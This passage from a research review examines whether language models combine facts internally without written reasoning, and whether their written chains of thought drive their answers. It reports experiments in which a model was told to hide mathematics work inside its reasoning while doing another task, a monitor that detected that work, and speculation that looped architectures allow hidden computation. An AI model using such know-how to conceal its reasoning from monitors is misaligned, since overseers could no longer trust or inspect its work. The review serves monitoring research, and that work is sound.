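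An unchanged answer has other possible explanations. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* that the edit may leave traces of the old fact. A model edited to say that Biden is president may still name Michelle Obama as the president's wife if it keeps a strong trace of Obama. In their tests on GPT-J, the old final answer was more common where the old fact had left a stronger trace. *CaKE* (2025) adds that some editing methods change only certain layers, so a model that looks up the fact in a different layer will still find the old version.

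*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, by Shi (2026), tested this kind of explanation more directly. After further training on a new fact, models stated it correctly at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on it. Shi then replaced the activations for the bridge phrase, such as "the country she is a citizen of", with those the original model produced for the new country's name. In Qwen2.5, when the questions were phrased as sentences to complete, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 54%.

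A direct link from the subject to the old answer would not depend on the bridge, so the questions that this replacement fixed had probably failed because the model was still using the wrong bridge. Shi used newer models and different editing methods than Ju and colleagues did, so direct links may still explain some of Ju and colleagues' results. Repeating the replacement on the questions that kept their old answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still gave the old answer, that would be much better evidence of a direct link.

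## Two-hop questions answered by combining facts inside the model

If a model answers the "Imagine" question by latent composition, its activations must represent John Lennon before they represent Yoko Ono. Researchers therefore look for the bridge entity (here, Lennon) inside the model, then replace it to see whether the answer changes.

### From the song to Lennon to Ono

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this route in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. The models had to complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model processes a sentence from left to right, so it first has the whole description of Lennon at "Imagine" and has to produce Ono at "is".

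The researchers read the activations at these two words with a method called Patchscopes. They copied the activations from one word at one layer into a second prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each and ends in an "x". The copied activations replaced those at the "x", and the model continued the text. If it wrote about John Lennon, the researchers concluded that the activations represented him.

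The table compares questions that three of the models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts. The researchers had already removed questions that a model could answer even when the song or its relation to the performer was left out. Each layer number is the average first layer at which the reading succeeded.

| Model | Two-hop answer | Bridge entity found at end of its description | Mean layer | Answer found at last word | Mean layer |
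|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | right | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| | wrong | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | right | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| | wrong | 48% | 7.4 | 33% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | right | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| | wrong | 57% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |

In the "Imagine" example, the early layers identify Lennon at the word "Imagine". The middle layers carry information about him to the word "is", and later layers use it to find Ono. Still later layers, at around layer 27 of 32 in LLaMA 3 8B, move her name into the output.

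To check the middle stage, the researchers blocked "is" from receiving information from "Imagine" over seven consecutive layers. If the model then no longer answered correctly, it had needed information that passed between those words in those layers. Combining this test with two others that looked for Lennon at the word "is", they detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model.

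If Patchscopes doesn't find Lennon, that is only weak evidence that the model used a direct link, because Patchscopes also missed the final answer in 14% to 29% of the questions that the models in the table got right. It found the bridge entity in LLaMA 3 8B just as often when the model's answer was wrong as when it was right, so finding Lennon doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

The order of the steps is less clear in longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied the same reading method to questions with up to four hops. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity still became readable before the answer. In four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the last word from layer 4.2 on average, whereas the first bridge entity was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick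 out the answer. An answer that appears so early could also be a guess prompted by the closing words of the question, like the relation-answer shortcuts that SOCRATES is designed to exclude.

### When the first step finishes too late

Suppose a model identifies Lennon at layer 12, but only layers 5 to 10 can supply the name of his wife. The forward pass has already gone through those layers, so the model fails the two-hop question even though it can answer each half separately.

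Biran and colleagues think many failures happen because the model finds the bridge entity too late. On average, LLaMA 3 8B found it three layers later in questions it got wrong than in questions it got right. But two of the six models found it slightly earlier in questions they got wrong, so the averages alone are weak support for this explanation.

Their better evidence comes from a test they call back-patching. They recorded the activations at a later layer, inserted them at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This adds no outside information, since the earlier layer receives only what the model itself computed later in the pass. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the word, at least one such transfer produced the right answer.

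In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful transfers at the end of the description mostly started from low layers, which gives the model more layers in which to finish the first step. The successful transfers at the last word mostly went from high layers to low ones, which lets the second step use facts that may be stored only in the low layers.

These percentages count the best result over many attempts. A 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs of layers, and the researchers could not know in advance which pair would work for a given question, so some of the successes may be luck. Pan and colleagues also report a failure other than lateness, in which the bridge entity is present so strongly that it outweighs the answer.

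Writing down the bridge entity is a simpler fix than back-patching when the model identifies it too late, because the next pass has Lennon's name from the first layer. Biran and colleagues themselves expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching for anyone who just wants correct answers.

### Measuring recall and use separately

A few months earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had measured the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 sentences of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

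For the first hop they defined an entity recall score:

recall = log softmax(W · norm(x))

Here x is the vector of activations at one layer at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". The function norm rescales x, W turns the result into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The recall score uses the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

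A single score is hard to interpret, so the researchers tested whether the score was higher when the sentence described Stevie Wonder. They compared the original sentence, about the singer of "Superstition", with one about the singer of "Thriller" and one about a plagiarist of "Superstition". If the model ignored the description, the original would score higher only half the time.

For the second hop they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder brings the model closer to what it would say about his mother if the sentence named him. They compared the next-token probabilities for the two-hop sentence, p₂, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

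consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The score rises as H falls, so a higher score means closer agreement. The researchers worked out which small change to x would raise recall fastest and whether that change would also raise consistency. As before, it would do so 50% of the time by chance.

| Share of sentences, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
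|---|---|---|---|
| First hop: recall higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop: recall higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop: more recall brings more consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence is substantial for the first hop and moderate for the second, and only the first-hop evidence gets stronger as the models grow. If this holds more generally, larger models are better at recognising whom a sentence describes but no better at using facts about that person. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why larger models still often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately.

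The second-hop test records only the direction of the effect, so a tiny improvement in consistency counts as much as a large one. It also covers only one layer at a time. The researchers believe their figures may understate the true ability because a model could use other routes.

For the 7B model, both hops passed together in at most 46% of sentences when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. The separate pass rates of 71% and 64% would produce a combined rate of about 45% if the two successes were unrelated, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

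Results varied widely between types of question. For questions about the president of the country with a particular national anthem, increasing recall increased consistency in 82% to 89% of cases. In SOCRATES, too, models did best when the bridge was a country. For the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) showed what the researchers call strong evidence for both hops. Their summary describes this as more than 80% of cases, but their threshold for the two hops together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

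In the 7B model, recall of the bridge entity peaked in the last layer, where it would be too late to use. This may be a fault of the measurement, because the recall score is calculated as though early layers were about to produce the next token, so it can miss an entity that the model has already identified. Patchscopes found the bridge entity much earlier.

### Invented people and real programming languages

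Tests on real facts can never fully rule out direct links, so Balesni and colleagues used invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, or trained them further, on the marriages and birthplaces of fictional people. One pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

Nobody had written about Russ before the experiment, so no pretraining document could have supplied the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The fine-tuning data stated in separate examples that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. A model that answers "Showing" therefore cannot have memorised the answer or learned to associate Russ with Showing from text that mentions both. Unless it guessed, it must have combined the two facts.

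There were 693 such pairs, and each question had 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions from these pairs.

The models recalled the individual facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another question, so the models had not even partly learned to combine the facts.

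The model's failure on two-hop questions probably isn't explained by fine-tuning having stored the facts in the wrong order. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. The model still failed when the researchers trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. They also tried rewarding the model for having the bridge entity in its activations at layer 10, but it learned to do this only for the training questions, not for new ones.

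Then they paired an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B was trained, for example, on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had to combine it with a fact from its original training, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, without writing any steps, the model got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones and about 20% of the two-hop questions. That last score is a little under a third of the roughly 65% it would have reached if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

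Latent composition remains the best explanation for the result as a whole, though Balesni and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that no shortcut could have produced it. They give Finland as an example of an invented person's country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might get from the name to Finland without having learned the fact, but no such clue connects a name with Scala.

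Models also had some success combining two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is poor evidence for latent composition because, as the researchers suggest, the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that contains both. When the prompt supplies both facts, the model has to connect them but doesn't have to retrieve either from memory.

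### Why the second fact matters more

Balesni and colleagues leave open why one real fact makes such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every fact by itself, but only some of the facts were combined in two-hop questions.

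After long training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in training combined with another fact, even if the first had not. If the second fact had only appeared by itself, accuracy stayed near chance.

When a question needs only one fact, such as "Where was Hay born?", the model's lower layers can look up the answer alone. The upper layers only have to turn it into output, so training on single facts never requires them to learn the facts themselves. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers have to look up the second. They can do this only for facts they have learned to use in the second step.

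Several results support this account. For single questions, a linear formula predicted the final activations almost perfectly from those at layer 5, so the upper layers were adding little. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. Training only the upper layers on the neglected facts, with activations as input instead of words, substantially raised accuracy on the failed questions. Making the model run the same four layers twice also raised it substantially, because a fact stored in those layers is then available for both steps.

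The models in Balesni and colleagues' first experiment had seen Hay's birthplace only as a single fact, but Scala's creator probably appeared in many kinds of text and question during pretraining. On this account, a model that knows a real first fact and an invented second one should fail. Balesni and colleagues did not report testing that combination.

Putting the second facts into higher layers did not help, possibly because those layers learned to respond to "Hay" as a word in the question rather than to Hay as the result of an earlier lookup. Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on activations, which may be why their fix worked.

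### Turning Texas into California

A more direct test of whether the model uses the bridge entity is to replace it inside the model while leaving the question unchanged. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

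The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of millions of features, each of which tends to activate for a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They then traced which features activated which others. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", promoted the answer "Austin". They also found a shortcut that operated alongside these two steps.

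Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers checked the result in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. The researchers then gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they swapped these in for the Texas features in the original sentence about Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

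A direct link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento, so the part of the model that finds the capital must use information about the state. The experiment does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the direct link, since both lead to Austin.

It is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists and make no claim about how common it is.

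A later study used a simpler tool that could handle more questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reads activations with a formula close to Yang and colleagues' recall score:

lens(x) = softmax(W · norm(J · x))

The new part is the matrix J, which estimates how a change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. With J, the formula picks out words the model is disposed to output at some point, even if not next.

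Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude represented "spider" in its middle layers and answered 8. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", and swapped the two values without changing anything else. Claude then answered 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-hop sentences and a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. In the other cases, the model may have used a different route, or the formula may not have captured its representation of the bridge.

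The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", so swapping it could change the answer without a second lookup. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model identifies the animal before finding its number of legs.

The same tool traced a silent calculation in Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the strongest reading was first the intermediate result 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49, in the last few layers. Replacing activations at these depths confirmed that the model was using these values. A model can thus work through the steps of a short calculation in order without writing any of them. It would have to do the same to find 160 silently in the book problem.

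### Information that is present but unused

A Patchscopes reading, like any probe, can find information that the model does not use. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in its activations whichever task it did. When the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, which the model still did in fluent Spanish.

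Even when the model uses the information, a probe may mostly pick up parts of it that have little to do with the answer. For 90 two-hop sentences, the researchers built a probe for each bridge entity by averaging activations over many prompts that implied it. They then split each probe into the word directions that their formula finds and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variation, yet swapping them changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers held the word directions fixed.

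A successful swap is therefore much better evidence of latent composition than a successful probe. The answer "Sacramento" shows that Claude can get from an internal representation of a state to that state's capital, but the sentence about Dallas would not normally produce the altered activations.

### When the model also writes a derivation

In all these two-hop experiments, the model had to answer as soon as the question ended. A model that first writes "The performer of 'Imagine' is John Lennon" does not have to give the final answer, Ono, right away. It may have computed that answer before it started to write, or it may have got only as far as Lennon. Probes and swaps run under direct answering cannot show which happened.

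A model's internal representations can depend on what it has to do next. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no number for the length of a line was readable in the word directions. The number appeared when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained. So finding Ono in the activations when the model answers directly does not guarantee that the model would also represent her at the start of a written derivation.

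The model can also get the bridge entity from text it has written. Pan and colleagues describe parts of a model's attention that pick up intermediate results from the text it has just written and carry them into the next step. If the answer comes through such a part, the model uses the written name to look up Lennon's wife, even if it could have answered without writing the name.

One result suggests that models rely less on silent steps when they write out their reasoning. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of Sonnet 4.5's layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop sentences fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the removal reduced accuracy much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly,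 so writing evidently made up for some of what was lost. But an unmodified model might still do the silent steps alongside the written ones, and the result on arithmetic may not carry over to two-hop factual questions.

A swap made after the model has written Lennon's name would be more informative. Researchers could replace Lennon with another singer in the activations at the question and leave the written text unchanged. If the final answer were the other singer's spouse, the model would still be combining the facts internally. If it remained Yoko Ono, the answer would have come from the written name or from a direct link between her and the song.

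## How much current models can answer without writing any reasoning

The best models in the SOCRATES tests, all from 2024 or earlier, answered only about 8% of the two-hop questions without writing out the bridge entity. Newer models do much better on such questions.

### Chains of unrelated facts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, built test questions from templates. The first part of each question produces a whole number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. The next part uses that number, N, to look up something else, such as the Nth US state to join the union or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 + N. One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Adding a part that asks for the state's motto or the prizewinner's year of birth makes a chain of three or four hops.

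Training text is unlikely to link Tesla's age directly to a chemical element, because people rarely have a reason to connect the two, although Greenblatt does not report searching for such a link. Each template has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. He also left out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appears beside the man's name so often that it can work as another name for him. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly gave 99.7% of the single facts and correctly answered 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so when it fails to answer directly, the difficulty is in combining the facts.

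GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5.

On a second set of questions, accuracy fell sharply when the models had to take one more step that depended on the earlier ones. In 2023, Leo Gao suggested that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. His test question was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The question had been public for years, so they might have memorised the answer, but Opus 4.5 also got 85.7% of similar new sums right. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%.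 Gemini's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it has to add them before it can look up the element.

Recalling the facts is part of the difficulty of multi-hop questions. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

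### What filler tokens add

Greenblatt's highest scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on filler tokens, which are extra tokens unrelated to the question. He put the numbers 1 to 300 after each question, and the model had to answer immediately after them.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
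| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The model runs each filler token through its layers like any other token, so it can keep working on the question at those positions and leave results in the activations for later tokens to use. This still counts as direct answering, because the filler is the same for every question and cannot contain the bridge entity.

Filler gives an ordinary transformer room for more parallel computation, perhaps including several attempts to recall the same fact. It does not allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Repeating the question five times helped about as much as filler did.

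Writing a derivation also gives the model extra tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. If a model does better with a derivation than without one, some of the gain could come from this computation, whatever the steps contain.

The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, which usually made it answer at once, and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and it may sometimes have failed to return the model's reasoning. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too. The unusual set-up could also have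 lowered Gemini's scores.

### A three-minute horizon

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) extended Greenblatt's work to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and several other areas. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop them from reasoning before they answered.

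To compare such different questions, they used the time a person needs to solve each one with pencil, paper and a calculator. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · ln t + b))

where t is the human solving time. The number a is negative and sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and b moves the curve towards longer or shorter times. The model's time horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 50%.

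GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Earlier research found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Ward and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

A three-minute horizon can overstate how much thinking the model does, because a person might spend that time on something the model recalls. A second scale used by Ward and colleagues is more useful here. It rates each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. Answering directly, GPT-5.5 reached 50% accuracy on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, or a page or two of reasoning.

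Ward and colleagues concede that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, but argue that many others depend heavily on reasoning, so the horizon tracks reasoning well, if imperfectly. That argument doesn't address contamination. If newer models have seen more of the test questions, some of the rise in the horizon could come from memory. A reference set like the one in the Zero-CoT Probe would help measure how much.

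### Thirty minutes, and a suspicion of contamination

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes without written reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's result.

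Rohan Subramani, who tested both models that month, also gave contamination as his best guess. He thought OpenAI might have trained Astra on the very problems in the test. Horizons had been doubling about once a year, but this one had grown more than eightfold between two successive models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also indicated that Astra could not carry out many more dependent steps per token than GPT-4.

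To check, he wrote 24 prompts, most of them new multi-hop questions that Astra was unlikely to have seen. He told the models to give the final answer as their first token. He ran two of the prompts 50 times each and the rest 20 times each, for 540 samples per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One question asks for an element through a chain of clues: the longest river flowing through Albert Einstein's birthplace, the farthest-downstream capital on that river, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, and the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani then shortened the chain by naming the birthplace, the river or the capital in the question.

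| The question starts from | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the capital | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The name of the river | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The name of the city | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four versions end with the same airport, surname and element. Adding a step at the start that requires knowing where Einstein was born cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, even though that fact is well known. Extra steps should have made little difference if Astra had been guessing from the ending, but we would expect such a drop if it was working through the chain and running out of layers. However, the 20% is only four correct answers out of 20, and guessing might do nearly as well because most surnames have between four and ten letters.

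Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four to five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol two to three. He describes his study as unsystematic. Its 540 samples are repeated runs of only 24 prompts, so they are weak evidence of how either model would do on other questions.

After these tests he no longer strongly suspected contamination. The main reason for suspecting it was that such a large jump in silent reasoning seemed impossible, and his results remove that reason. They do not show that the figure of 30.9 minutes is unaffected by contamination, because Astra may be good at combining facts and also have memorised answers to competition problems.

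### Later tests of Astra

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) used random calculations to follow up on Subramani's work, because no model could have memorised the answers. Each calculation sets a few variables and then changes them over many lines, for instance by subtracting one from another. Astra handled about four times as many steps as Sol before its accuracy fell below 50%.

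Some of that lead came from shortcuts. On long calculations with only one variable, Astra could predict the result without doing every step. The post's author therefore made new versions without multiplication and division, since those operations can make some results more likely than others. All the models did worse on these, but Astra could still handle about three times as many steps as the others. This is good evidence that memorised answers don't explain all of the improvement.

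*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 of Ward and colleagues' benchmarks. The table compares Astra's direct answers with GPT-5.5's on some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k (school word problems) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
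| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The improvement is uneven. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, about twice the length that Subramani thinks it can manage, so the number of lookups alone doesn't determine whether it succeeds. Adding 500 filler tokens raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points, but filler lowered accuracy on one set of numerical questions.

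Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit a sensible curve. On the short-answer benchmarks, the fit put Astra's time horizon at two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. They believe the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

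That range includes the AI Security Institute's 30.9 minutes, but this only weakly supports the estimate, which depends on the imaginary results. Changing the number and length of the invented benchmarks moved the middle estimate between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. One commenter objected that nothing shows Astra would fail every two-hour task, and preferred to say only that its horizon is probably more than 8 minutes.

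Nor does a long horizon mean that Astra is reliable on short questions. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the slope of the curve, a, was −0.554. Success reaches 80% where a · ln t + b equals ln 4, or 1.386, so the human time at that point is

18.7 × e^(−1.386 / 0.554) ≈ 1.5 minutes

On this curve, Astra fails one in five questions that take a person a minute and a half.

### Running the same layers again

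Astra's architecture may explain some of the improvement. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth, or looping, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details later.

Subramani suggests that looping could help Astra by giving it several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Running the same layers twice also helped in experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

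Sebastian Raschka points out that looping adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, so a model may need fewer written steps. The model can still write out its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth is a poor guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, since Astra could handle seven times as many steps as GPT-4 in the original random calculations.

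*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises the possibility that the depth limit applies only within each token. In some looped designs, the early passes for one token can read what the late passes computed for the token before it. A hidden calculation could then continue for as long as the text does, even if the text were meaningless filler. OpenAI has not said publicly whether Astra works this way, though one commenter thought OpenAI's statements ruled this out.

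Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributes the models' better performance without written reasoning to improved pretraining. Subramani finds greater intelligence an unsatisfying explanation because it leaves out what allows the model to recall and combine more facts without writing them down. Pretraining could provide such a mechanism if it teaches the model to use more facts as second steps, as it did in the small transformers that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained. Nobody has published a test that separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of looping in Astra.

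### What a correct direct answer now shows

Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math on MATH problems with new numbers, and it answered 31.3% of them correctly without writing any reasoning. Suppose a model always gives an answer it has memorised, and answers a fraction c of comparable new questions correctly. A correct direct answer is then 1/c times as likely if the model has memorised it as if it hasn't. For Qwen this ratio is 1 / 0.313, or about 3.2. If the chance that Qwen had memorised an answer was 50% beforehand, a correct reply raises it to about 76%.

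Results on GSM1k suggest that Astra can answer about 97% of school word problems without written reasoning or memorisation (c ≈ 0.97), unless GSM1k has itself entered the training data. A correct answer without written reasoning is then only about 3% more likely when Astra has memorised it than when it hasn't (a ratio of 1.03), so it raises an even chance of memorisation to just 51%. The Zero-CoT Probe would need harder questions for a model this good at direct answering, because memorised answers could barely raise the score.

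Astra could probably produce 160 for the book problem without writing anything, whether or not it had seen the problem before. Any derivation it wrote might then play no part in reaching the answer, and the same is true of a growing range of harder problems. But these tests all forbade written reasoning, so they don't measure how often a model ignores its own steps when it is allowed to write them.

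In one example from the system card, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Nothing in that text could have led to the answer, but it may have helped as filler, and the question required only recall.

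Astra still had to write out its reasoning on harder problems. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a second model that read its reasoning and actions detected the mathematics every time.

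## Testing whether the answer depended on the written steps

Tests of direct answering don't show whether a model uses its written steps when it has them. To find out, researchers look for the final answer in the activations before the model writes the first step, or change the steps and see whether the answer changes too.

### Reading the answer before the first step

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to read a model's answer just before its reasoning starts. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, whether a statement fits a description of something like three books on a shelf, whether an action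 is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the colon for 500 questions and let the model write its reasoning and answer. They then averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

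w = μ_yes − μ_no

For 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations at the colon pointed in the direction w. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answers with "yes" scores higher than one it answers with "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The table gives the range over the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average.

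| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

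On the first two tasks, the probe almost always predicted the model's answer before the model had written a word. The last two columns come from a second test, which used 50 correct runs for each model and task. The researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or had GPT-5 edit it to imply the opposite answer, and then let the model answer again.

On the anachronism questions, the models hardly needed the written reasoning, and their answers could be read in advance. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers, so the text can overturn an early answer.

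Cox and colleagues treat the removal test as direct evidence that the answer exists before the reasoning, but their results on logical deduction give some reason for doubt. Removing the reasoning changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, yet the probe's AUC was only 0.690. The answer may have been present in a form that such a simple probe cannot detect, or the model may have computed it after the ellipsis, while processing the words "So the best answer is:". In the second case, the model did not need the reasoning to produce its answer, but the answer did not exist beforehand.

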